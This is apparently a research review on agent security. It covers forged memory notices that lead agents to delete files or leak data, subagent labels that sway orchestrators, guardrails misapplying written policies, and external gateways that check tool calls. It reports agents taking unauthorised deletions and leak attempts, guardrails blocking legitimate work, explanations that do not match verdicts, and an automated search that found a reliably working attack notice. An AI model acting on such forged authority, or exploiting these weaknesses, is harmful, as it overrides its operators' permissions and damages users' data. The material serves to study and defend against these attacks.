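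The agents may have been willing to act on anything in their memory, whether or not they believed the forged authority. Leong tested this on ten endpoints by replacing the forged notice with a casual request from a colleague, who claimed no special role and explained that the directory held old scratch files. The standing instructions did not prohibit deletion, and this time there was no written request to preserve the files.

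All ten endpoints carried out the casual request, each in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Six obeyed it more often than they obeyed a forged notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, never acted on the forged notice but often did what the colleague asked. Doing a colleague a favour that no policy forbids isn't in itself a security failure, but the agent acted on a plausible reason without proof that a colleague had written the note.

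Results for GPT-5.5 suggest that an official tone can make a forgery less effective. The model never deleted files when a notice made emphatic claims of authority, but it deleted them in 84% of trials when the notice was a calm request that claimed no authority. It had apparently learned to refuse a certain style of message. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify speakers more by style than by markers. A security test that uses only emphatic forgeries will therefore overestimate how well a model resists calm ones.

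Claimed authority mattered more when the agent's instructions prohibited the action. In a separate test, Leong gave three models read-only access and had the user ask for a deletion. Only the note in memory varied:

- A note that claimed the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised led to a delete call in 53 of 150 trials.
- A note of the same length that gave a practical reason for the deletion led to none.
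- A note that forbade deletion led to none, and neither did having no note at all.

GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of the 53 calls, GPT-5.1 made the other three, and GPT-5.5 made none. GPT-4.1-mini broke the rule every time it was falsely told that the rule no longer applied, although none of the models broke it when given a good reason to. This is the study's clearest evidence that a false claim of authority can cause an unauthorised action.

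### Permissive and restrictive instructions

Most of the high failure rates come from permissive instructions, which told the agent to consult its memory and did not mention deletion. Leong also wrote restrictive instructions that gave the agent read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion. In the main test of the restrictive instructions, Leong used 50 new notices generated by GPT-5.1 and fixed the models, the number of trials and the analysis in advance. Across 7,500 trials with fifteen models, there were 132 delete calls (1.76%), all from three of the models.

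The software had also wrongly logged all 500 of the original GPT-5.5 trials as refusals to delete, when they had failed because the provider rejected a setting. Leong repeated the trials in October. These trials were valid, and GPT-5.5 made no delete calls.

The failure rate fell from 12.9% to 1.76% under restrictive instructions, but the notices and models had changed too, so the drop cannot be attributed to the instructions alone. A smaller experiment varied the instructions and the notices separately for five models. With the original fixed notice, o4-mini issued a delete call in 96% of trials under permissive instructions and 40.5% under restrictive ones. With new notices, the rate was zero under both. Forbidding deletion more than halved the original notice's success rate, but changing the notice had a larger effect. Three of the other models failed too rarely for Leong to separate the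 two effects.

The layout of the conversation also affected the results. Leong tested eight models under restrictive instructions, using two arrangements of the same material. The first ended with the contents of memory and the second with a message from the user. GPT-4.1-nano's failure rate rose from 50.8% in the first arrangement to 68.4% in the second, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 28.8% to 5.2%. The arrangements differed in several details, so the position of the last message may not be the cause. Still, a developer could easily make the same changes without considering them relevant to security.

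Leong also checked whether the agents would delete files when properly authorised. In the first arrangement, Gemini 3 Flash Preview never obeyed a forged notice, but it also carried out none of 50 authorised deletions. Its miss rate of zero is therefore not evidence that it can detect forgeries. A test that reports only misses would give the same score to this model and to one that correctly told forged notices from genuine ones.

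### Why voiced doubt is weak evidence

A developer might ask the agent to examine its context for forged claims before it acts, and then look for signs of suspicion in its answer. Leong tried this with the same ten endpoints. The result depends heavily on how one measures suspicion. In a repeat of the original experiment, a search for words related to fabrication flagged all 150 responses from GPT-4.1-mini, which issued a delete call every time. Two model judges who read the full responses never agreed that GPT-4.1-mini had called the notice a forgery. Almost all the responses used these words to say that there was no sign of fabrication.

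Two days before that repeat, Leong ran a fuller version with new notices and two sets of instructions for the examination. Of the 3,000 responses, 509 included a delete call. Both judges found doubt about the notice in only 25 of these, or 12 after removing duplicates. Agents therefore rarely doubted a notice openly and obeyed it anyway. Across all responses, the judges found doubt in 2,508, and only 1% of those included a delete call.

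Doubt and refusal went together within a single response, but the doubt is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 expressed doubt and deleted nothing in every trial where it was asked to examine the notice, but it issued a delete call in all 150 trials where it wasn't asked. A developer who questioned the model about forged notices would have wrongly expected it to refuse them while working.

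The wording of the instruction also mattered. When GPT-4.1-mini was given a short instruction to inspect the context and report any findings, it expressed doubt in 141 of 150 trials and issued six delete calls. A longer instruction listed signs to look for, asked whether the claims seemed authentic or fabricated, and ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request. With that instruction, the model never expressed doubt and issued a delete call every time. In further tests, the number of deletions rose as Leong added parts of the longer instruction to the shorter one.

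Some of the suspicion also had little to do with the notices. Given a harmless maintenance note that asked for nothing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed doubt in all 150 trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in 101. A model that doubts everything when asked to look for problems is not detecting forgeries, and a guardrail that blocked actions whenever the model expressed such doubt would often block legitimate ones.

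Asking for an examination can still be worthwhile. Five of the ten endpoints issued delete calls when given no instruction but issued none under either instruction, and another two issued none in any of the three conditions. But the improvement depends on the model and on wording that an attacker may be able to influence, and a developer can measure it only by counting tool calls. The judges were also models, and no human checked their decisions.

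### Hiding or proving an agent's identity

Claims about an agent's identity can also be false. In some systems, an orchestrator (an agent that distributes work) chooses which of several subagents may change files and whose advice to follow. Each subagent has a label that describes the model behind it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when these labels are false. In each of their 1,890 tasks, three subagents served the user and a fourth had been given a dangerous goal, such as ignoring security risks or carrying out an attack hidden in a web page.

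Labels showing which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family strongly affected which ones it consulted. It obtained the dangerous subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were truthful and 74.6% when they were reversed. The labels had a smaller effect on the system's actions. The dangerous response determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

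Some of these differences may come from the models behind the labels. Mao and colleagues attribute the differences to the labels alone, which their design can't support. They used seven kinds of label, three dangerous goals and three rules about how many subagents to consult, making 63 combinations for each scenario. Each combination used one of four sets of models. In their examples of a changed label, the set of models changed too.

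When another subagent's evidence contradicted a dangerous response, the orchestrator still adopted or executed that response in 72% of cases, averaged over 16 systems. In tasks where one subagent recommended a dangerous action, consulting all four made a safer response available 84% of the time, but the safer response determined only 25% of outcomes. The risk continued to spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterwards.

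The researchers then tried three remedies with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, running in three agent programs. The first replaced every label with a neutral letter. The second, attestation, checked each subagent against a trusted list and gave the orchestrator proof that its label was genuine. The third required a fresh check of the evidence before each change to the system. A judge model scored the harm remaining at the end of each task, from 0 for a safe result to 100 for severe and lasting damage.

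| Agent program | No remedy | Identity hidden | Identity attested | Check before each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Final harm scores were higher with attestation in all three programs, by 6.5, 0.2 and 2.8 points. The 0.2-point difference is too small to mean anything. Even the 6.5-point difference is only about a third of a step on the judge's original six-level scale, and Mao and colleagues give no margins of error for the scores. The results are good evidence that attestation didn't help against this threat, and weaker evidence that it increased harm.

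Attestation didn't help because it verifies only which model is running, and the dangerous goal was in one subagent's private instructions. A genuine GPT or Kimi model passes the check whether or not it has a dangerous goal. Attestation does prevent one model from posing as another, but the orchestrator had been using a subagent's model identity to decide whether it should be allowed to change the files. Identifying the model more reliably doesn't settle that question. Leong found the same limit in an external monitor that checks signatures on memory notes, since a properly signed note can still contain an attacker's request.

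Mao and colleagues suggest that harm increased because proof of identity makes a label more persuasive. Another of their scores, which measures how much authority the orchestrator gives a subagent without supporting evidence, offers a partial check on this explanation. With attestation, the score rose from 4.7 to 5.7 in OpenCode, where harm increased most. In Pi, it stayed at 4.5 while harm increased by 2.8 points, so persuasive labels can't easily explain the increase there.

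Hiding identities improved results in 20 of the 24 combinations of measure and program, and the researchers recommend it as the most consistent remedy. It made orchestrators more alert to security risks, for example, but final harm rose slightly in two of the three programs. Requiring a check before each change left final harm almost unchanged in all three programs and raised the time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds. None of the remedies reliably reduced final harm, and it isn't known whether they would work better with another orchestrator.

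### Newer models and individual deployments

Newer models generally did better. In Leong's test of the fixed notice on 45 endpoints, a company's earlier models tended to obey the notice more often than its later ones. In another test, which gave agents longer conversations, three recent Gemini Flash models failed in at most 2.5% of trials, while the older Gemini 2.5 models failed in 80% to 100%. Eight Anthropic models never issued the forbidden call in 14,613 responses, although a content filter stopped 255 of these. Leong didn't test whether the models would have carried out a legitimate request in the same setting.

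Mao and colleagues' results are more mixed. In each of the three model families with an earlier and a later version, the later version left less final harm in OpenCode. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 17.9, while GLM-4.7 scored 34.3. But Kimi-K3, which left the least harm of all, still followed the dangerous subagent in 92% of the cases where other evidence contradicted it.

A model's age is therefore not enough to predict whether it will resist false claims. In the longer conversations, failure rates among the GPT-5.6 models ranged from 0% to 72%. o3 and o4-mini, which are designed to reason at length, were among the models most affected by the fixed notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the standard forgeries but deleted files in 69.3% of trials when the instruction appeared among routine tasks.

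Average failure rates hide these differences. In the test with 50 notices, the average was 12.9%, but eight endpoints never failed and thirteen failed more than 5% of the time, including GPT-4.1-mini at 41.4%. Under restrictive instructions, the overall rate was 1.76%, but GPT-4.1-mini failed in 24% of trials and accounted for 120 of the 132 failures. The overall rate would have understated the risk for a company whose agent used that model.

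Even a success rate measured on the right model is an average over notices. Of the 50 notices in the restrictive test, 29 never worked on GPT-4.1-mini and 12 worked at least half the time. An attacker who can experiment with the same model will use one of the 12. Leong automated this search against a defence written into GPT-4.1-mini's prompt, and within 50 queries the search found a notice that worked every time. A similar search against Claude Sonnet 5 failed after 900 queries, so how much searching helps an attacker also depends on the model.

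The behaviour of a deployment can also change after its owner has tested it. GPT-5.4 obeyed forged notices in every trial in July 2026 and in none on 19 August. GPT-5.2 obeyed them in no trials in July, 24.2% in mid-August and 9.3% two days later. The test scripts or wording had changed between some of these dates, so the models may not have changed. A comparison under identical conditions avoids this problem. Providers sometimes attach an identifier to each response that shows which version of their system produced it. When Leong sorted GPT-4.1's responses by this identifier, one version had issued the forbidden call in 1 of 126 trials and another in 16 of 74, although both had the same model name.

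## Experiments on applying a written policy

A guardrail can misapply a policy even when it has correctly identified the requester. Several research groups have tested how well models apply policies by giving a model a written policy it was not trained on, along with a conversation or request, and comparing its verdict with a known answer. Most of the tests have the model judge whether a chatbot's messages broke the rules, and only a few have it judge whether an agent may take an action.

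### From policy to verdict

A reasoning guardrail reads the policy and the case. It picks out the relevant rules, compares each with the facts, and then works out whether an exception applies and which rule takes precedence if two conflict. It then gives a verdict, usually with reasons and the numbers of the violated rules. The model does all this in one stream of text, and ordinarily no separate program checks that it has finished one step before starting the next.

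Suppose a shop's support agent can issue refunds under this policy:

1. Refund orders placed in the last 60 days if the customer asks.
2. Do not refund final-sale items.
3. Rule 2 does not apply to faulty items.
4. Do not refund more than £200 unless the order record contains a manager's approval. This rule takes priority over all the others.

A customer logged in to her own account asks for a refund on a £260 final-sale coat she bought three weeks ago. The warehouse has confirmed that the zip is broken, and the record contains no manager's approval. Rule 1 allows the refund, rule 2 forbids it, rule 3 lifts rule 2, and rule 4 blocks the refund until a manager approves it. The correct verdict is to block the refund under rule 4.

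A guardrail that applies the exception and checks no further rules will pay out £260. One that stops at rule 2 will block the refund, which is the right verdict for the wrong reason. A test that scores only "allow" or "block" would mark that verdict correct. The mistake appears only when the manager approves the refund and the guardrail still blocks it.

Now suppose the coat cost £150, and the customer writes that it isn't faulty but doesn't suit her. Rule 2 forbids a refund, but a guardrail that reacts to the word "faulty" will apply the exception and allow the refund.

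### Training on policies that change

A model trained on one fixed list of harms can do well in training without using the policy it is given. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training guardrails on many different policies. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as a rule that allows returns only for orders from the last 60 days, and used language models to expand these to 5,000. They combined related rules into 40,000 policies, with a median of three rules each. Language models wrote conversations in which a chatbot followed or broke each policy.

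GPT-4o labeled each conversation by checking it against one rule at a time, and a conversation failed if it broke any rule. DynaGuard had to learn to check a conversation against the whole policy at once. Three people reviewed 743 of the harder examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels. In the first stage of training, DynaGuard learned to reproduce the labels, with written reasoning in a third of the examples. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded good answers. The training data also included conventional safety data.

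Labelling each rule separately makes the labels more reliable, but it gives no clear way to handle a rule that changes the effect of another. GPT-4o would mark the coat refund as a violation of rule 2 unless it was also given rule 3.

*SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, describes training data in which the content stays the same while the policy changes. The team edited the policy by widening a rule, adding an exemption, changing the evidence a rule requires or altering a rule's priority, then worked out the label again. Because the same content can be safe under one version of the policy and unsafe under another, a model that memorises the content's usual label will get some of these examples wrong.

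SingGuard was also trained on more than a million examples of written reasoning. Each example goes through the rules in order, marks each one as a hit, a miss or not applicable, and bases the verdict on the first rule that matches. This works if each rule contains its own exemptions, but a guardrail that reasoned this way about the coat would stop at rule 2 before reaching rule 3.

### Scores on unfamiliar policies

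Hoover and colleagues built the DynaBench test set for DynaGuard. It has 543 conversations, whose policies contain 13.8 rules on average and up to 91. None of the rules appears in the training data. The researchers report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a guardrail misses violations or raises false alarms. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1, GPT-4o-mini 70.1 and the largest DynaGuard model 73.1.

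Most of DynaGuard's ability came from training on varied policies. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, scored 26.7 before training and 33.3 after training on conventional safety data alone. After training on DynaBench labels, it scored 75.9. The test set comes from the same project as the training data, so a company's own policies could be harder.

SingGuard's benchmark includes 2,000 cases with changed rules. The change reverses the correct verdict in only half of them, so a guardrail that always gave the content's usual label would score 50%. Across all the tests of changing policies, average accuracy was 64.7% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B and 74.2% for SingGuard, which was trained for this problem and ran in its slowest, most deliberate mode.

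In *The AI Agent Code of Conduct*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tested "Policy as Prompt", a method that needs no training. A model extracts rules from a company's design documents, security engineers review them, and a second model receives the reviewed rules as a prompt and applies them. On a human-resources application, GPT-4o classified 73% of 100 inputs and 71% of 100 outputs correctly. On a security-operations application, it scored 70% on inputs and 68% on outputs. With so few cases, each figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The two smaller models tested scored between 32% and 66%, although Kholkar and Ahuja conclude that smaller models can also enforce policies effectively.

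The policy may also be incomplete before anyone enforces it. OpenAI's o1, the best model at extracting rules, found 53.3% of the requirements that security engineers had identified for the first application and 19.4% for the second. Unless reviewers noticed the gaps, a guardrail that applied such a draft perfectly would still allow actions that the missing rules would have forbidden.

### SafePyramid's three levels

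Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, built a test that separates reading a rule from resolving conflicts between rules. It has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies. Policies at the first level, L0, contain rules that a model can apply one by one. L1 adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditional rules, which can make one stricter. L2 rewrites the policy in invented terms that the policy defines, so a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training.

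The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model listed every violated rule and no others. For the "one rule at a time" rows, the researchers asked the model about each rule separately, supplied the other rules relevant to it, and then combined the answers.

| Model and method | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
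| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to reason about a written policy supplied at run time, but it got only 2.0% of L1 cases completely right when it read the whole policy. Asking about one rule at a time raised its score to 42.3%. The model could apply many of the rules but could not find and combine the relevant ones by itself. Asking about one rule at a time is easier, but it requires someone to have already worked out which exceptions belong to which rules.

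These scores understate how well the models judge individual rules, because one wrong rule makes the whole case count as wrong. Zhang and colleagues also report how far each model's list differs from the correct one. For GPT-5.5, their figures imply about 0.6 wrong rules per case at L0, one at L1 and two to three at L2. The average policy has 16.1, 28.7 and 33.0 rules at the three levels, so GPT-5.5 was wrong on roughly 4% of rules at the first two levels and 6% to 9% at the third. Much of the fall from 54.0% to 35.3% may therefore come from longer policies. But exceptions account for more of most models' errors at L1 than any other kind of rule.

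Many of these errors resemble the second coat example. Models applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, although other parts of the conversation showed that it didn't apply. At L0, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else.

The test's labels are also imperfect. Language models wrote the policies and decided the labels by majority vote, and experts who checked a sample agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the same task. The average case violates five to seven rules, so the test provides little evidence of how often a guardrail would block a conversation that violates none.

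### Order and wording

Shuffling a list of independent rules doesn't change what the policy allows, so it shouldn't change a guardrail's verdict. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by giving guardrails the same policies with the rules in different orders. The accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, which gave its verdicts without written reasoning, fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B fell from 75.6% to 72.8% without reasoning but stayed at about 77% with it.

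Average accuracy can hide changes in individual verdicts, because new errors may cancel out corrected ones. Qwen3-4B's verdicts were consistent across orderings 79.6% of the time without reasoning and 89.1% with it. But reasoning didn't guarantee consistency. GuardReasoner-3B, which writes out its reasoning but was trained on fixed safety categories, had the lowest consistency of the four models, at 65.7%.

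Li, Zhao and Xiao also deleted only the rule that each unsafe conversation had broken, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B correctly changed its verdict in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B without reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard often seems to have reacted to a conversation's general character instead of the rule that made it a violation. The researchers were presenting a competing guardrail, trained on varied policy lists to avoid these faults, but their results for the other models are still a useful warning.

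A policy's wording also affects how well a model applies it. SafePyramid's L2 policies express the same kinds of rules as L1 in invented terms, and GPT-5.5's exact score fell from 35.3% to 12.9%. The L2 policies are also somewhat longer and were written by a different model, so the new vocabulary may not explain the whole fall. Real policies contain product names, internal role titles and ordinary words with special meanings, though not fictional concepts. An administrator who reorganises or rewords a policy should therefore test the guardrail again, even if the rules' meaning hasn't changed.

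### What written reasoning adds

The best way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to compare the same model with and without written reasoning. Hoover and colleagues did this for DynaGuard; Li, Zhao and Xiao for Qwen3-4B; and Kazemi Rad and colleagues for their own guardrail, AdaGuard.

| Model and test | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Seconds per check, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
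| DynaGuard-8B on DynaBench (F1) | 72.5 | 73.1 | 2.3 and 6.7 |
| AdaGuard on unseen policies (F1) | 86.6 | 88.2 | 2.6 and 11.6 |
| Qwen3-4B on GuardSet-X, a set of policy cases (accuracy) | 75.6 | 77.3 | 0.2 and 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B on an altered DynaBench (accuracy) | 63.1 | 65.0 | 0.2 and 7.0 |

Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured the DynaGuard times. The research groups used different hardware, so only the two times within a row are comparable. Reasoning added at most two points and made checks about three to forty times slower. AdaGuard also generated about nine times as much text, which raises the cost of each check.

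In the last row, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by only two points with reasoning, but its F1 rose from 26.9 to 55.1. These scores imply that, per 100 cases, reasoning increased the violations it caught from about 7 to about 21 and added about 13 false alarms. Reasoning made this model much more likely to flag a case, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

Li, Zhao and Xiao found a larger effect after training. On the altered DynaBench, a model they trained to give a verdict directly scored 68.1%, and one that wrote out its reasoning scored about 73.1%. Their design, Latent Policy Guardrail, reasons in ten internal steps that it never puts into words. It scored 72.2% and took 0.87 seconds, nearly five times faster than the version with written reasoning. It still lists the rules it classifies as violated, but an auditor can't read the reasoning behind the list.

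Reasoning helps most when the policy is difficult. It raised the F1 of Kazemi Rad and colleagues' main model by seven to nine points before reinforcement learning on policies they had marked as hard, while scores on easy ones barely changed. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest on SafePyramid made little difference at L0 but increased a score that allows small mistakes by 5.5 points at L1 and 14.5 at L2.

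More reasoning can also make a guardrail worse. On unseen policies, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model had an F1 of 86.7 at low reasoning effort, 86.6 at medium and 77.7 at high. GuardReasoner-8B, which was trained on fixed safety categories, scored 51.1 on DynaBench without reasoning and 22.0 with it.

To teach AdaGuard when to reason, Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared its verdicts after reasoning with separate verdicts it gave without reasoning. Near the end of training, reasoning had corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the judgements where the model chose to reason, and had made a correct one wrong in about 17%. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently twice. Even so, the small net gains in the table may hide many changes in both directions. Letting AdaGuard decide when to reason gave the same F1 as reasoning every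 time, 88.2, and cut the average time from 11.6 to 7.5 seconds.

### Decisions against stated permissions

Access control involves a narrower question than most of these policies, such as whether a person with a given role may read a given record. *LLMAC* (2026) proposes using one fine-tuned language model for all such decisions. The model would combine permissions based on a person's role, permissions based on circumstances, and permissions granted by a resource's owner, and it would explain each decision.

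*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites OrgAccess, an earlier benchmark of invented organisations on which GPT-4.1 struggled to follow access rules that affected one another. The paper itself studies models that turn questions into database queries, where each role may see only certain tables and columns. Database permissions have exact definitions, so code can check whether the model should have refused.

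In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), models trained to output only an access label were about 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate than models trained to write a response. The models that wrote responses more often refused people who should have had access, which the paper links to strict enforcement. The paper calls these errors "false negatives", the reverse of the term's usual meaning for guardrails.

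*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) studied permissions for smartphone apps, such as access to a user's location. The researchers collected 307 short statements of people's privacy preferences and 14,682 decisions by people and models. They report that models can make secure, informed decisions and sometimes help people avoid mistakes. But a short statement of preferences leaves many cases undecided, so the user and the model can disagree without either being wrong. Company rules about payroll or refunds usually have a right answer, and a model's agreement with a user's preferences is weak evidence that it would apply such rules correctly.

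### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

An auditor reads a guardrail's reasons to learn what caused its verdict, and reasons that reflect that cause are called faithful. *ConsisGuard* (2026) requires that a guardrail's reasons apply the policy correctly and that its verdict follow from those reasons. In the coat example, a guardrail that cites rule 2 and blocks the refund fails the first requirement but meets the second. Few developers test for either. According to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), existing reasoning guardrails generally come without analysis of whether their explanations are faithful.

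SingGuard gives a one-word verdict before its reasoning. Its developers found that the reasoning could simply justify that verdict instead of checking the policy afresh. They changed the training so that rewards for a correct final answer no longer reinforced the initial verdict, which made the model freer to revise it.

A guardrail's verdict may not depend on its reasoning, even when the reasoning is written first. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) tested guardrails that reason before giving a verdict. When the researchers had a guardrail write its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. They conclude that the verdict is fixed before the reasoning begins. Stable verdicts alone don't establish this, because reasoning that does determine the verdict could also reach the same answer each time. A second experiment supports the conclusion better,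 since the same base model performed equally well when trained to give the verdict directly. The paper acknowledges that this may mean only that current moderation tests are too easy for reasoning to help. The AdaGuard and SafePyramid results on harder policies favour that explanation.

Another way to test a model's stated reasons is to change one fact and see whether the decision changes with it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) did this with several models. When a probability in the scenario was raised, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92% to 97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. This mismatch doesn't prove that the explanations are unfaithful, because a faithful explanation can mention a fact that other facts outweigh. However, some factors that substantially changed decisions did not appear in the explanations,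 which is harder to reconcile with a faithful explanation. An auditor reading those explanations would not learn what had changed the decision.

A model can reach a correct verdict while citing evidence that isn't real. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) found that image guardrails often cited visual details that were not in the image. A new training method improved how well the stated reasons matched the images by about 20%, while accuracy stayed about the same. Measuring only the verdicts would not have revealed the problem or the improvement.

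Explanations can also affect an agent for reasons unrelated to their content, since any warning can make an agent look safer by stopping it from working. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studied guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's proposed action and send the prediction back to the agent. When the researchers replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B had a rate of following safety requirements 3.5 points higher than with the real explanation, but its task completion rate was 10.5 points lower. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1, but the agent completed only 13.7% of tasks.

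### From moderating text to authorising actions

The difficulties with exceptions, order and unfamiliar terms come from reading a policy, so they probably also arise when a guardrail judges tool calls. Scores on a standard safety test carry over less well to checking agents. Li, Zhao and Xiao tested guardrails on HarmBench, one such test, and on PolicyGuardBench, which measures how well they detect policy violations in the steps taken by web agents. Their guardrail beat GPT-4o on HarmBench, with an F1 of 96.4 against 82.3, but GPT-4o scored higher on PolicyGuardBench, with 87.8 against 77.9.

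A conversation also usually contains the evidence a moderator needs, whereas judging an action may require facts held elsewhere, such as the finance director's approval in the salary-file example. A test that supplies every relevant fact in the text measures how well a model applies the policy, but not whether the deployed system would have given the model those facts.

Actions also build on one another. The study of predictive guardrails ran an agent's proposed actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could do no harm, to check their consequences before the agent proceeded. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score was 84.7, and violations still occurred later in the task because the agent's later decisions did not take the sandbox results into account.

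## Comparisons with rules enforced outside the model

When code outside the model checks every tool call, it can stop a forbidden action even if the agent has believed a false claim or misread its policy. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers built such checks and compared them with models' own refusals or with a model acting as judge. The checks nearly always enforced their rules correctly, but they differed in which attacks the rules covered and how much legitimate work they stopped.

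### Refusals by fifteen models

In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios designed to make an agent use a dangerous tool without proper authority. The scenarios came from incidents in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues' study of agents in a live environment. In two scenarios, the attack was in a document that the agent retrieved. Kodathala ran each model on each scenario five times, varying the randomness of its output, and counted a refusal only if the model never made the dangerous call.

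Claude Fable 5 refused all eight scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three each, and Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused four. Qwen3 Max refused one of four, and its provider's usage limits prevented it from completing the other four. Each scenario changes a model's score by 12.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The scores probably understate a model's chance of refusing a single attempt, because one failure in five runs counts against it.

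In another test, Kodathala hid an instruction to leak data inside an otherwise harmless log, then made the log longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log was about 500 tokens long but tried to leak the data at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. Five models made 12 attempts in total, and Kodathala's gateway, a program that checks tool calls before they run, blocked them all. The gateway doesn't read the log, so the log's length didn't affect it.

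### How the gateway decides

The gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials to log in to. It first establishes who sent a message, then checks what that person may do:

1. **Signature.** The user's software signs each message with a secret key. The signature covers the user's and session's identifiers, a fingerprint of the text, a random number and the time. The gateway has a copy of the key and recomputes the signature. Nobody without the key can produce a match, and changing one word of the message makes the signature invalid.
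2. **Time window.** The gateway rejects the message if its timestamp falls outside a set window, normally 300 seconds.
3. **Single-use number.** The gateway rejects a random number it has already seen, so an attacker can't capture a valid message and send it again.
4. **Link to the action.** The first verified message ties the session to one user. Each tool call must then include the identifier of that user's latest verified message.
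5. **Role.** The gateway looks up whether the user's role, such as owner, member or guest, may use the tool. It denies any tool that the policy doesn't list.
6. **Arguments and frequency.** The gateway checks details such as file paths, web addresses and recipients against permitted values, and limits how often the agent can use each tool.

An attacker may convince the agent that the owner approved an action, but the gateway still applies the permissions of whoever signed the latest message. In the salary-file example, the employee's claim about the finance director would have no effect. Even a genuine approval wouldn't help, because none of these checks accounts for one person's consent to another person's request. The director would have to make the request, or an administrator would have to change the policy.

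### Blocked attacks and a blocked payment

With the gateway in place, the share of attacks that reached a tool fell to 0% for all 15 models. Kodathala had set the caller's role to non-owner, and every scenario needed a tool that the policy reserves for owners, so the gateway was bound to block them all. Kodathala acknowledges this and argues that the benefit is getting the same result with every model. But a gateway that denied every call would also have scored 0%, and the test included no legitimate requests to check whether this one would allow them.

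A comparison on nine of the Agents of Chaos incidents shows more clearly what checking identity adds. The full gateway blocked all nine, while a version that checked arguments but not identity blocked four. In the other five, the attacker used a tool that the owner also needed, such as the shell. The simpler version did not check who was making the request, so it had to allow the tool for everyone or for no one. Kodathala modelled the simpler version on another published design but didn't run the original software.

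A third test used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, with a policy that let agents send money only to known payees. The gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Blocking that payment reduced the completion rate on tasks without an attack from 100% to 80% for both models tested, which implies that there were only five such tasks. Neither model had let an attack succeed without the gateway, so in this test the gateway reduced usefulness without lowering the attack success rate.

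The gateway also controls only the tools connected to it. When Kodathala left an agent program's built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those and never contacted the gateway. An operator can disable the built-in tools or block the agent's other network connections. The strongest option is to keep passwords and other secrets on the gateway, so tools that bypass it can't log in to anything.

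Kodathala alone designed the gateway, adapted the attacks and wrote the policy that blocked them, so attacks written by someone else would be a harder test.

### Signed notes and limited permissions

Leong, whose experiments with forged notices showed how often models act on false authority, also built an external monitor with two checks. The first covers notes that enter the agent's memory. Legitimate notes are signed, and code discards any note without a valid signature before the model can read it.

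The second covers deletions. Before the model runs, the host issues a token, a signed, single-use permission that names a tool and a folder and expires after a set time. The model never receives the token. When the model proposes a deletion, code compares the path in the tool call with the folder named in the token.

Leong tested nine scenarios with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each scenario 50 times per model. In five scenarios, the note had altered text, an expired date, a single-use number that had already appeared, no signature, or a signature made with the wrong key. The monitor rejected all 750 of these notes.

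This result follows from the design, because the code is written to reject such notes. The trials ended before any model ran, so the model couldn't affect the outcome. Repeating the trials adds little, just as entering the same wrong password 750 times tests a login page about as well as entering it once. The result also holds only if the key stays secret and the code has no mistakes.

One mistake Leong found was that the monitor accepted a note dated ten minutes in the future, because it calculated a negative age and treated the note as recent. An attacker would have needed the signing key to exploit this, and Leong fixed it.

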